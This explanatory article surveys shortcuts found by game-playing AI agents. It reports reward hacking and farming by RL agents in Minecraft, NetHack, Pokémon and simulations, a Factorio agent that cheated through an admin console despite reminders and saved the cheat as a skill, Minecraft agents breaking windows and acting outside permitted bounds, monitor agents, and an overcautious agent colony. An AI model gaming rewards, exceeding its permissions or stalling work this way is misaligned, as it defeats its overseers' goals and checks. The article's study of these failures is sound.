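### What Bethesda toned down

Pagliarulo said that the developers had to "consciously tone down" some behaviour because it broke quests, and that designers need some control over the scenes they create. Bruce Nesmith, a senior designer, told Porter that the team did leave in an unplanned behaviour that it noticed in testing and liked. Players could ride a unicorn that was meant to be an enemy if they killed its guardians without drawing it into the fight.

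Exactly what Bethesda changed is less certain. Paavo points out that characters can't pick the player's pockets in the released game, although the 2004 preview had raised the possibility that they would steal from the player. But Paavo knows of no evidence that Bethesda built whole systems or major behaviours and then cut them. Bethesda may have done much of the toning down by changing settings and schedules.

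Vagrant0 suggested that the modder whose character kept sneaking around raise the character's Responsibility above 40, give him plenty of gold, or make him a member of the inn's faction. Raising Responsibility above 40 prevents him from stealing. The gold is supposed to let him buy food instead, though it does nothing if Paavo is right about buying. As a member of the faction, he can go on taking food from the inn's tables without it counting as stealing.

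Some players thought the game had lost too much. In the GamesBeat article, which Bitmob first published in 2010, a player who had spent over 200 hours in Oblivion could readily recall only one unusual event, a fight to the death between two archers in a forest. He found the characters wooden and asked why Bethesda hadn't at least kept the old settings as an option. But he accepted that most of the wilder behaviour had been destruction or theft, and that it sometimes left the world devastated by mass murder.

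It is hard to say how much unpredictability the changes removed, because these players were comparing the released game with one they had only read about. Bacon_ has filled a video channel with strange behaviour from the released version. Players may also miss some of it. In the fan interview, Bethesda said that its unscripted version of Fargoth's theft worked, but that players "would have never noticed" what he was doing unless somebody told them.

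Bethesda simplified the system further in its next Elder Scrolls game, Skyrim. PC Gamer reports that the studio cut the Aggression and Responsibility scales from 0–100 to 0–3 and renamed Responsibility "Morality". It also reports that Skyrim's characters seem unable to commit crimes of their own accord.

The thefts in Oblivion show that a programmed goal can lead an agent to steal without any learning, if the rules allow theft. People can also trace the causes of these thefts. Bacon_ says he can usually pinpoint why a character in his videos is misbehaving, and Ohtimbar steals because of his Responsibility setting, a single number that anyone with the Construction Set can change. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such setting to correct, and Oblivion provides no evidence about what that kind of agent would learn to do.

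## What shortcuts have reinforcement learning agents found in open-world games?

Reinforcement learning agents have found many shortcuts in large, open-ended games, but in the cases researchers describe, the agents seldom destroyed or took anything. Some agents received false credit, a reward for a result they had not achieved. Others farmed, collecting a small reward repeatedly instead of moving on. The clearest cases of learned destruction come from smaller, enclosed games. The fullest account of a shortcut in Minecraft concerns VPT, the OpenAI agent that collected rewards for items it had not properly made.

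### How VPT learned to play

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, describe an agent that plays Minecraft by seeing only the screen and acting with a keyboard and mouse 20 times a second. When the researchers trained an agent from scratch by reinforcement learning under these conditions, it never learned to collect logs reliably, but it sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, which skips the logs and planks that sticks normally require. Logs are hard to learn to collect because even an agent already facing a tree needs 60 consecutive attack actions to gather one. An agent that attacks at random half the time would manage this with a probability of (1/2)^60, or about one in a billion billion. A log in a house wall takes as long to break as a log in a tree, so the agent trained from scratch was also unlikely to discover that it could dismantle houses.

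The researchers therefore trained their agent to imitate human players first. They paid people to play while a program recorded every key press and mouse movement, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a separate model to infer each action from the video frames before and after it. This model then labelled the 70,000 hours of internet video that the agent learned to imitate. Baker and colleagues call the resulting agent the foundation model. They also made an early-game model by further training a copy of it on the first five minutes of videos in which players seemed to be starting a new world, about 3,000 hours in all.

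RL began only after that. Each episode started in a fresh world and lasted ten minutes. The goal was to get a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes. The researchers ran about 1.4 million episodes.

### What the reward paid for

The researchers listed everything a player would need to make a diamond pickaxe and attached a reward to each item. The agent would never have made a pickaxe by chance, so it would have learned nothing from a reward for the pickaxe alone.

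| Item | Number rewarded | Reward for each | Most the agent can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
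| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 | No limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 | No limit |

An agent that collected everything on the list, including three diamonds and one diamond pickaxe, would earn 40 points. Only 8 of those are for the diamond pickaxe, and the other 32 are for steps toward it. The limits on most items stop the agent from earning points indefinitely by piling up planks or mining the same stone again.

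Baker and colleagues warn that these rewards can still be deceptive. Once the agent has a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down. But that leaves the crafting table on the surface, and the agent needs it to turn the cobblestone into a stone pickaxe.

### The crafting table that could not be used

VPT found a shortcut in Minecraft's recipe book, a menu of things a player can make. Normally, a player clicks an item, the game lays out the ingredients in a crafting grid, and the player takes the finished item. Dharna and colleagues (2026) report that the agent clicked an item and closed the inventory before the game had filled the grid. The item then appeared in the inventory, although the agent had spent no materials. The game did not count this as crafting, and the agent could not use the item, but the reward function still counted it as obtained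 and rewarded the agent.

The hacked reward was therefore for an intermediate step. The agent earned its point for a crafting table but had no table to put down, so it could not make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone or go any further along the list. The limit of one table may have made things worse, because the agent would presumably have earned nothing more for making a real one, and the reward would no longer have guided it towards the step it had skipped.

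Stopping at the phantom table was a poor way to maximise reward. Baker and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999. A proficient player makes a crafting table after about 970 actions, wooden tools after 1,390 and stone tools after 2,790. At that pace, an agent with a real table would get a wooden pickaxe 420 actions later, worth 0.999^420, or about 0.66, after discounting, and a stone pickaxe 1,820 actions later, worth about 0.16. An agent with only a phantom table can't earn these rewards or any later ones. But an agent that hasn't yet learned to make a pickaxe earns 1 point from either table, and the phantom one is easier to get.

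*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching RL, shows how easily people can mistake undertraining for a bad reward. With a reward of +5 for falling into a pit, the agent headed for the pit because it had not trained enough to find the better route. With a reward of +20, the pit was the best choice. The agent behaved the same way in both cases, and the researchers at first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking. VPT's glitch resembles the +5 case because, although the reward function had a real flaw, an agent that had learned more would have had good reason not to rely on it.

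The early-game model did not come to rely on the glitch. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers think it had a stronger habit of crafting properly, because players in its training videos consistently made tables and simple tools. Even before RL, it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model. After RL, it made iron pickaxes in more than 80 per cent of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20 per cent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. It earned about 25 points, compared with about 13 for the agent that started from the foundation model. An agent this capable would lower its total by relying on the glitch.

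During RL, Baker and colleagues also penalised the agent for departing from the behaviour it had learned by imitation. The penalty's weight started at 0.2 and was multiplied by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 training rounds, ending at about 0.03. Without the penalty, even the early-game model stalled after 100,000 episodes and obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. But the agent that started from the foundation model was trained with the same penalty and still used the glitch, so staying close to human play in general was not enough to prevent it.

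There is good evidence that the glitch existed, since the account comes from the researchers themselves. How much damage it did is less certain. The 2022 paper doesn't mention it, and reports that the agent trained from the foundation model learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, but failed to smelt iron. The paper attributes this failure to the foundation model's very low initial chance of smelting anything. The 2026 account describes an agent that failed to learn even what it needed for a pickaxe. Mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, so the two descriptions cannot both fit the same finished agent, and may come from different training runs. A phantom furnace would also explain why an agent could not smelt, but neither account reports one.

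### Did VPT loot villages?

VPT learned to take items from villages by imitating Minecraft players, who often empty village chests. Baker and colleagues report that the foundation model, before any reinforcement learning, found villages and collected rare items from their chests. They trained another copy on recordings of people building a simple house in ten minutes, and saw it "more frequently raiding villages" and hunting animals. They don't explain what the raids involved or whether the agent damaged any buildings. Neither model was trained with rewards, so neither had discovered that taking items would earn more reward.

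The RL stage could have turned this habit into a shortcut. Taking an iron ingot from a chest would presumably have earned the usual 4/3 of a point and let the agent skip making a stone pickaxe and a furnace and mining the ore. But Baker and colleagues report no looting by the agents they trained with RL. They report how often these agents obtained each item, which would not reveal where a particular ingot came from. With ten minutes in a random new world, an agent may also have rarely come near a village.

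### A hallucinated Oracle

An agent in NetHack also earned credit for something it had not done. NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game in which the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of more than 50 randomly generated levels and bring it back to the surface. In one of the smaller tasks that researchers also use, the agent has to fight, manage its supplies and find its way down to a character called the Oracle, somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels.

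*Motif* (2023) presents a method for guiding an agent through such a task. A language model judges which events in the game look like progress, and its judgements become a second reward alongside the task's own. An agent trained this way reached a success rate of 40 per cent on the Oracle task, where earlier methods had often failed altogether. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent stayed on the first level and hunted for a yellow mold, a NetHack monster that causes hallucinations when eaten. Once the agent had killed and eaten the mold, every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance at random. Eventually one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the task's reward function recorded a success.

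An agent can rely on this trick because it gets many chances. Suppose a nearby monster has a 1 in 400 chance of looking like the Oracle at each step. The chance that it does so at least once in 300 steps is 1 − (399/400)^300, or about 53 per cent. The agent only has to survive and wait, and *Motif* describes it waiting thousands of steps for a yellow mold to appear.

The same program gave the reward and measured success, so the problem was not visible in the 40 per cent figure and became clear only when somebody watched the agent play. *Motif* calls the failure "misalignment by composition". The language model's judgements of progress matched human intuition well enough on their own, and the failure arose when the researchers combined them with the task's reward. The agent killed a monster to get its reward, but killing monsters is ordinary play in NetHack, and no other player lost anything.

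### Farming monsters and flowers

Researchers usually train agents on the full game of NetHack by rewarding increases in score, since an agent in training would almost never win. The score rises when the agent kills monsters, collects gold or descends to a new level. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the standard software for training agents in the game, recommended the score for comparing methods but questioned whether rewarding it would be enough to teach an agent to win. Agents playing a monk did best in its experiments, reaching dungeon level 5.4 on average.

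The doubt proved justified in the 2021 NetHack Challenge. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" on early levels and kill monsters repeatedly instead of going deeper. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) confirms that many teams raised their scores at the expense of progress through the dungeon. However, it attributes these strategies to the teams, and the competition included hand-programmed bots, whose median score was three times that of the deep RL agents. Some of the agents may therefore have been programmed to camp, and neither source says how many learned to do so by RL.

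Researchers still reward agents for their score, but they no longer trust it as a measure of progress. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains its NetHack agents on changes in score and separately reports how far they got towards winning. The separate measure makes camping easier to notice, but agents still have an incentive to camp.

An agent in Pokémon Red got stuck even earlier. The game requires players to travel between towns and win battles, and an agent can take tens of thousands of actions before it achieves anything that a designer would obviously want to reward. Peter Whidden, whose account appears in Dharna and colleagues' collection, therefore tried rewarding the agent for seeing new things. His program kept a store of shrunken screenshots. If x is the current screen and d(x, xᵢ) is its difference from a stored screen xᵢ, the agent earned a reward when

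min d(x, xᵢ) > ε,

where the minimum runs over all the stored screens and ε is a threshold. The program then added x to the store.

At first this worked, and the agent quickly left the room where the game begins. It then stopped at a spot in the starting town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. The animations combined in so many ways that the program kept classifying the screen as new, so the agent earned more reward by standing still than by walking to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold ε until the animations alone no longer made a screen count as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map.

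StarCraft II agents also found a way to earn reward repeatedly from the same enemies. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers who trained them, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents earned reward for damaging an enemy's health or shield. Some enemies' shields recover over time, so instead of finishing these enemies off, the agents let the shields recharge and then attacked again.

In each of these games, designers had added or borrowed a reward for progress because the real goal was too rare or too distant to learn from. Farming that reward stalled progress but left the game world mostly unchanged. The Pokémon agent, for example, did no damage by watching flowers.

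### The agent that collected items and starved

A later Minecraft experiment used a reward that could easily have encouraged looting. The researchers started with a version of VPT that OpenAI had trained to obtain diamond pickaxes, and rewarded it for collecting items according to their rarity: 1 point for common materials such as wood and dirt, 5 for materials such as coal, and 25 for rare ones. They gave no reward for eating, finding shelter or avoiding injury, because they wanted to see whether the agent would learn to survive anyway, since it could collect items only while alive.

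The agent gathered common and rare materials well, but it kept dying of hunger or from dangers at night, and it never learned to eat or build a shelter. The same researchers trained another agent with rewards for exploring and staying alive and a 300-point penalty for dying, and it learned to avoid monsters and to behave differently after dark. The first agent's failure was therefore probably due in part to its reward, which made survival useful only indirectly. The researchers also blame its earlier training, which had taught it to gather and craft but not to look after itself.

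This result weakens the argument that agents will leave houses alone because they need the shelter. The agent had a comparable reason to protect itself and didn't act on it. The result also shows that an agent doesn't automatically discover everything that would raise its reward, including destructive shortcuts. The researchers do not report that the agent robbed chests or took buildings apart, although doing either would have raised a reward that counted only items.

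### Learned destruction in smaller games

None of these studies reports an RL agent that learned to demolish buildings or rob chests in an open-world game. The nearest cases come from two kinds of multi-agent experiment, neither set in an open world.

In work published in 2019, OpenAI researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) report in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that the playground held three to six agents, three to nine movable boxes and a few ramps. An early version had no boundary, and Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. In response, the OpenAI researchers enclosed the playground and penalised agents that left it.

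The hiders then learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the barricades using the ramps. The researchers had hoped for this kind of invention. But the hiders also discovered that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at a particular angle, a flaw in the simulated physics let it pass through the outer wall, where the seekers could no longer reach it. This is close to a destructive shortcut, because the hiders gained an advantage by permanently removing something that others needed. However, the hiders were supposed to obstruct the seekers, and the researchers objected to their use of the physics flaw, not to their barricades. The loss of the ramp mattered only within the contest.

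Perolat and colleagues (2017) trained a group of agents in a small two-dimensional world where each agent earns reward by collecting apples. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare doesn't recover. As the agents became better at collecting apples, they exhausted the patches, and the group's total reward fell. Later in training, some agents learned to drive others away with a beam that temporarily removes an agent from the game. With fewer agents harvesting at once, the apples lasted longer.

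Competition discourages agents from leaving resources to regrow. Suppose leaving the last apple in a patch would allow six more to grow. An agent on its own would give up one apple to gain six. If it shares the patch with 11 equally quick agents, it can expect to get only half an apple of the six, so it does better to eat the last one now. Nobody owns the apples, and collecting them is what the designers asked for. The harm comes from all the agents doing it at once, as when players on a crowded Minecraft server cut down every tree.

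| Case | Kind of shortcut | Game | What others lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom crafting table | False credit | Minecraft | Nothing |
| Hallucinated Oracle | False credit | NetHack | Nothing |
| Killing monsters on early levels | Farming | NetHack | Nothing |
| Watching flowers and water | Farming | Pokémon Red | Nothing |
| Letting enemy shields recharge | Farming | StarCraft II battles | Nothing beyond the normal fighting |
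| Pushing ramps through the wall | Destruction or taking | Hide-and-seek | Ramps that the seekers used |
| Stripping apple patches | Destruction or taking | Small harvesting game | Future food |

The lack of destructive cases in the larger games is only weak evidence that agents there don't learn such behaviour. Most of these researchers were trying to make agents more capable, and they noticed a shortcut when it stopped the agent from progressing, as ghost crafting did in Minecraft. An agent that took ingots from a village chest would have progressed faster, so its designers would have had less reason to check how it got them.

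### Do more capable agents find more shortcuts?

Pan and colleagues also tested whether reward hacking gets worse as agents improve. They used their nine deliberately flawed rewards, five of which led to reward hacking, across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave one consideration too little weight, some measured the wrong thing, and others measured the right thing in only part of the environment. The researchers trained agents of different sizes on each flawed reward and scored them on the intended reward.

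In four of the five cases of reward hacking, the true reward fell abruptly when agents passed a certain size and began to behave differently. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true goal was to keep everyone's journey short, but the agent earned reward for a high average speed. Smaller models learned to merge by slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

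Stopping earned a higher reward because one stationary car lowers the average speed less than a merge that slows every car. Suppose that 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and one is waiting to join. If it merges and every car slows to 25, the average speed is 25. If it stays put, the average is (20 × 30 + 0) / 21, or about 28.6, even though the people in the waiting car never arrive.

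Greater capability sometimes helped. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger models flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so the flawed reward and the true one both rose. Even so, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.

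These tasks were small and specialised, and size was only one rough measure of capability. Later accounts from open-ended games suggest that the kind of capability matters. Earlier agents had not found the hallucination trick in NetHack, and *Motif* suggests that its agent may have found it because the language model's guidance made it better at exploring. Dharna and colleagues conclude that no environment should be presumed free of exploits just because weaker agents have found none. In Minecraft, however, the less skilled version of VPT got stuck on phantom crafting tables, while the version that already knew how to craft went on to find diamonds. By the same reasoning, an agent that explores more widely is more likely to discover that house walls contain logs, but one already quick at finding and felling trees has less to gain from using them.

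## What have language-model agents destroyed or taken in Minecraft and Factorio?

Language-model agents have smashed windows, dug holes that other players fell into, and changed parts of a Minecraft world they were told to leave alone. In Factorio, a game about building automated factories, one agent used an administrator's command to create resources instead of producing them. None of the accounts discussed here describes an agent robbing another player to finish a task sooner. The accounts are hard to interpret because a broken window can result from the model's choice, a misread instruction or the software that moves the character.

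### How a language model plays

A language model needs other software to control a game character. In Minecraft this is often Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how agents at Google DeepMind used it. The model writes a short program, for example one that walks to certain coordinates and mines every iron ore within 16 blocks. The character carries out the program, and the model receives text listing the character's position, health and inventory, anything the program found, and any errors. The model then writes the next program. It never sees the screen, but Mineflayer reports exactly which blocks are nearby, even those behind solid rock.

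*Collaborating Action by Action* (2025) introduced Mindcraft, a platform that connects language models to Minecraft characters through Mineflayer. By default, the model can only use ready-made commands. According to the project's page, *Mindcraft*, users can also let the model write and run its own code but should not do so on public servers, where other people could trick it into writing harmful code.

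Rewards from the game don't train a prompted agent, so if it takes a house apart for wood, the cause must be its prompt, its tools or its earlier training. The tools alone could cause it. A program that mines every log within 16 blocks would mine the logs in a wall as well as those in trees, and a list of log positions doesn't show which logs support a roof.

Damage can therefore have three kinds of cause. In goal pursuit, the model knows that other people value the window but breaks it because this helps with the task. In a misunderstanding, the model misreads the instruction or doesn't realise what its action will do. In a tool error, the software does something that the model did not ask for. A record of the model's commands can often reveal a tool error. If the model's only command was to go to a chest and a window broke on the way, the route-finding software caused the damage. Distinguishing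 goal pursuit from misunderstanding is harder because it requires evidence of what the model knew.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a shared server

The most alarming account comes from the X user repligate, whose group used Mindcraft to put two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus, on a Minecraft server with human players. The post's ID encodes its date, 18 October 2024. Micael copied the text to a discussion forum in *AI trying to play Minecraft*.

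According to repligate, Opus was harmless and often forgot to act in the game because it was busy role-playing in the chat. Sonnet turned requests into objectives. When players said they needed gold, it set out to collect as much as possible, wrote critical notes about its own performance and changed its strategy when something failed. The players rarely saw it at work, but they came across holes it had dug, and repligate often fell into them.

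Sonnet sometimes brought items back to a chest in the players' house. According to repligate, it smashed the windows every time it went in or out, and never used the door or dug through the walls.

Later, the players asked Sonnet to protect them. It teleported from one player to another every few seconds and killed any monsters nearby, which worked very well. When someone told it to protect repligate in particular, it wrote code that also built a barrier of blocks around repligate, who at first thought this was an attack. When repligate ran away, the code kept building around the new position.

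The holes Sonnet left are a side effect of mining, and human players leave them too. Breaking the windows comes closer to a destructive shortcut, since Sonnet went through them instead of the door to deliver items. repligate suggests that this route may have taken the fewest actions. The account doesn't mention Sonnet stealing anything or injuring a player.

But it is unclear whether Sonnet chose that route. Glass breaks faster by hand than wood or stone, so route-finding software that could dig but not open doors would go through a window every time, even if Sonnet had only issued a command to go to the chest. The damage was regular, which fits a fixed rule like this at least as well as it fits a decision. Sonnet's habit of learning from failure would not have corrected the problem either, because each trip reached the chest.

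The barrier looks more like a misunderstanding. Surrounding someone with blocks does keep monsters out, and "protect" doesn't specify that the person should still be able to walk around. A program that repeatedly looks up a player's position and places blocks there would behave the same way whether the player was fleeing or strolling, so the way the code followed repligate may be less sinister than it seems. The account does not establish that Sonnet knew repligate wanted it to stop.

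Although both models used the same software, comparing them doesn't rule out the tools as the cause, because Opus did so little in the game that it may rarely have gone to the house.

repligate called Sonnet's behaviour the closest thing they had seen to "Bostrom-style catastrophic AI misalignment". This refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a powerful AI could cause disaster by pursuing a harmless-sounding goal too far. As evidence, the thread is a first-hand anecdote. It has no command logs, full prompt or count of sessions, and repligate naturally picked out the memorable moments. Anthropic has also replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet several times since 2024, so the account says little about how current models play.

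### The Diamond Maximizer

In *Detecting AI Agent Failure Modes in Simulations*, a LessWrong article that links to repligate's post, Andrzejewski describes an experiment he ran for a hackathon. He asked a language model to fill part of a Minecraft world with diamond blocks without affecting anything outside it. The area was 100 blocks long, 100 wide and 320 high.

This agent could issue administrator commands, so it did not have to mine or carry anything. The main command was /fill, which replaces everything in a box with a chosen type of block, up to 32,768 blocks at a time. Filling all 3.2 million blocks would take at least 98 of these commands. After each set of commands, Andrzejewski's program prompted the model to continue. The model's input always included its original instructions, but only its last ten actions.

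At first, the prompt gave /fill as an example, and the model also used other commands. It created chests of diamonds and put diamonds on creatures. Some of these commands affected the world outside the permitted area, and some crashed the game. Andrzejewski does not list what changed outside the area, but he identifies one cause: @e, Minecraft shorthand that selects entities such as creatures and dropped items. Unless the command adds a limit, @e can select entities well beyond the boundary. A command to give diamonds to all of them would break the rule even if it contained no forbidden coordinates.

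The agent misunderstood what the command does. This wasn't a destructive shortcut, because changing things outside the area didn't help the agent fill it. Andrzejewski then revised the set-up twice.

| Version | Change to the set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | None; the prompt gave /fill as an example | Effects outside the area, and crashes |
| Second | The prompt emphasised /fill | Fewer of these problems, but the agent drifted away from diamonds |
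| Third | A second model checked the agent's actions | The agent filled the area with diamond and left the surroundings alone |

In the second version, the agent placed only diamond blocks for its first five to ten actions. Around action 14 it began placing diamond ore, and at action 22 it filled an area with gold ore. Over the next 20 actions it seemed to be building a castle out of gold, glass and other blocks. The switch came at about the same point in several trials.

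Andrzejewski suspects that the model occasionally picked an unlikely word, such as "ore" instead of "block", and then followed the pattern of its own recent actions. The ten-action memory makes this plausible. If the agent first switched materials at action 14, then by action 24 its memory held only actions from the switch onward. He does not report testing this explanation separately. Whatever the cause, the agent spent commands on gold, which an agent maximising diamonds would not have done, so the name Diamond Maximizer describes its prompt better than its behaviour.

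The checker in the third version was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. It periodically looked at the agent's actions, with no memory of earlier checks, and reminded the agent of its goal when the agent strayed. All five attempts with the checker succeeded, compared with none of five early attempts. If the changes had made no difference, the chance of all five successes falling in the later group would be 1 in 252. But Andrzejewski had also changed the prompt, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed. He writes that the checker eliminated drift, but also that it struggled to recognise subtle drift, perhaps because he is describing different stages of its development.

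The prompt encouraged much of the agent's behaviour. In the final version, Andrzejewski told the model that it was an "all-powerful god" whose sole purpose was to produce diamonds, and that it could do anything within the area. If the area had contained a village, turning it into diamond would have followed his instructions. Destruction inside the boundary is therefore weak evidence of how the model would treat other people's property.

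Only the boundary tested the model's restraint, and its wording in the published prompt is less firm than Andrzejewski's description suggests. He writes that he explicitly told the agent not to affect anything outside the area, and later to use only /fill. The prompt restricts the agent to coordinates inside the area, but it contains no separate instruction to leave the surroundings alone and no ban on other commands. It ends with an instruction to maximise diamonds "in every way possible".

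### The Factorio cheat that became a skill

An agent in Factorio also had access to administrator commands, but it could use them to cheat. Players of the game mine ore, build machines to turn it into products, and use some of those products to research new technologies. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the game to test a harness, which is software that gives a language model tools, a lasting memory and a way to hand out subtasks to other agents.

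In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played for seven days and completed 24 of 196 technologies. Early on, a reset of the game world cut its completed technologies from five to one. Karten and colleagues cite the reset as an example of the model handling irreversible actions poorly, but they don't explain what triggered it. The model may have misunderstood what a command would do, or a tool may have failed. It is least likely that the model reset the world to pursue its goal, because the reset erased its own progress.

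In a different run, an agent discovered that it could use RCON, a remote console for controlling a game server, to make resources appear directly inside its assembly machines. It did this even though the harness was sending it a scheduled instruction not to cheat, and it then saved the method as a reusable skill. Karten and colleagues consider this failure central to safety.

This cheat is the clearest case of goal pursuit in these experiments. The agent had been reminded not to cheat, so a misunderstanding is unlikely, and the commands had their intended effect. The designers had left the console accessible, but the agent chose to use it. The cheat meets two of the three conditions for a destructive shortcut, since it earned progress and skipped the mining and transport that the game normally requires. It doesn't meet the third, because the commands created the resources from nothing and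 nobody lost any.

Saving the cheat as a skill gave a prompted agent something like the habits that trained agents learn. Prime Agent leaves the model unchanged and stores useful procedures on disk. A stored skill normally belongs to one session, but an agent can ask to make it available to later ones. Karten and colleagues do not say whether this skill was available beyond its session. Either way, the agent could reuse the cheat without having to rediscover it each time.

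They recommend giving agents only the permissions they need, checking the game's state independently, and keeping records that let people remove contaminated skills. The first measure would have prevented this cheat, since the agent could not have created resources without console access.

The evidence is stronger than repligate's in one respect, because Karten and colleagues had a record of the run and were reporting a failure of their own software. But it is a single case. They don't name the model, quote the reminder or say how many other runs offered the same opportunity, so the case can't show how often an agent would cheat this way.

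### The dragon and the Observer

In the Google DeepMind experiment, Faldor and colleagues gave four agents a much longer task in Minecraft: defeat the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of the game, by any means "within the rules of survival mode". All four ran on the company's Gemini 4 Argon model. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

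A fifth agent, the Observer, followed the run without playing. It had instructions to check the players' claims against the record and report any specification gaming or invented results. It flagged no specification gaming, and Faldor and colleagues found none in the sample of logs they reviewed.

This is evidence that the team won without an obvious cheat, but the agents had less opportunity to cheat than the one in Factorio. The researchers had disabled cheat commands and prevented the players' programs from writing files or starting other processes on the server. They had also told the agents not to exploit flaws in the environment or its evaluation. The result therefore doesn't show whether the agents would have used an administrator console if they had had access to one.

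No one asked the Observer to look for damage or theft. The team made its first base in a village, where it found lava and built a portal. One agent scouted for food, beds and flint, and collected bread. Faldor and colleagues do not say whether any of this came from villagers' houses or farms. If it did, taking it did not break the agents' instructions, because survival mode lets players take such things. An observer looking only for broken rules would have nothing to report even if a team emptied a whole village.

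The line between clever play and gaming was also sometimes unclear. The agents' programs could read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase, which human players cannot see. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped into the void within six minutes of one another. Their characters died and returned to their beds, the empty region unloaded, and the dragon reset. Faldor and colleagues point out that human players also use the void as a quick way to leave. A stricter judge might object to agents rescuing a failing fight by making the game unload a region, but the jump destroyed nothing that belonged to anyone else.

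Programming errors, rather than deception, seem to explain two false reports in the run. Because of one such error, an agent called auratian announced a success that had not happened. It corrected itself two minutes later and blamed a faulty branch in its program. Another agent, janesick, burned to death carrying twelve blaze powder and one second later reported that it was returning with them. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. The timing suggests that a program sent janesick's message without checking what had happened.

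The Observer ran on the same model as the players, so it may have shared their blind spots. Faldor and colleagues also describe only one run, their first attempt, on Minecraft's Easy setting. The run shows that a team of agents can finish the game without any specification gaming the reviewers recognised, but not how reliably.

### Fifty agents and a cooked chicken

The agents in an experiment called Civ50 did almost the opposite of recklessly pursuing a goal. Y Combinator Labs and a start-up called Olam Labs put 50 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, into one Minecraft world for three hours and told them to build a thriving civilisation. According to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*, the agents could exchange messages, run programs and share documents, but the researchers didn't appoint a leader or assign jobs.

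The Civ50 agents began by cutting down nearly every tree within reach of their starting point, which took about 90 seconds. This was probably ordinary play by a large group that had just started the same job at the same time. A new settlement needs wood, the researchers had not asked the agents to save trees, and press accounts do not report a later shortage. Still, the felling resembles what happens on a crowded server where nobody replants, and it is the nearest thing in Civ50 to exhausting a shared resource.

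Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports that when night fell, monsters killed 22 characters before the twentieth minute. They lost only their equipment when they died, but the colony became extremely cautious. Ada, an agent who had become leader because her name came first in the directory, told the others to wait in lit, closed shelters until they received short tasks. Some agents asked for permission before removing grass. Four of them spent 11 minutes deciding who should apply one piece of bone meal, Minecraft's fertiliser, to one wheat plant.

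With most of the colony indoors, food ran short. Ada threw a cooked chicken to Noor, a hungry agent, but a third agent, Esme, picked it up and ate it. The group held a review that avoided blaming anyone and made a rule that agents must leave rations in chests labelled with the recipient's name instead of throwing them. The English word "throw" appeared in 7 messages before the incident and in 125 messages afterwards, 85 of which were warnings.

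PlayGround.ru's *Ученые поручили 50 агентам ИИ построить цивилизацию в Minecraft* describes the food as bread, but both Berliner Zeitung and Xataka's *Pusieron a unos agentes de IA a jugar al Minecraft* describe it as a cooked chicken. The more important uncertainty is whether Esme meant to take it. Minecraft characters automatically pick up items they walk over, so Esme could have picked up the chicken by accident. Eating it normally takes a separate action, but Esme might not have known that it was meant for Noor. Named chests address this sort of misunderstanding by recording who should get the food, but they would not stop an agent determined to steal it.

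The colony's response is evidence that language-model agents can create rules about property without being specifically told to. It's weaker evidence that they respect property in general. The researchers ran the test once with one model, and they asked for a thriving civilisation, which gave the agents a reason to cooperate that the Diamond Maximizer prompt didn't. The agents also had very little worth taking.

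The same model behaved differently in Bed Wars, a Minecraft contest in which each team tries to destroy the other's beds. The researchers also had ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents play this game against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, the GPT agents came up with much more aggressive strategies, while the Claude agents played more defensively. An agent that is cautious in Civ50 may therefore not be cautious in a game with different instructions.

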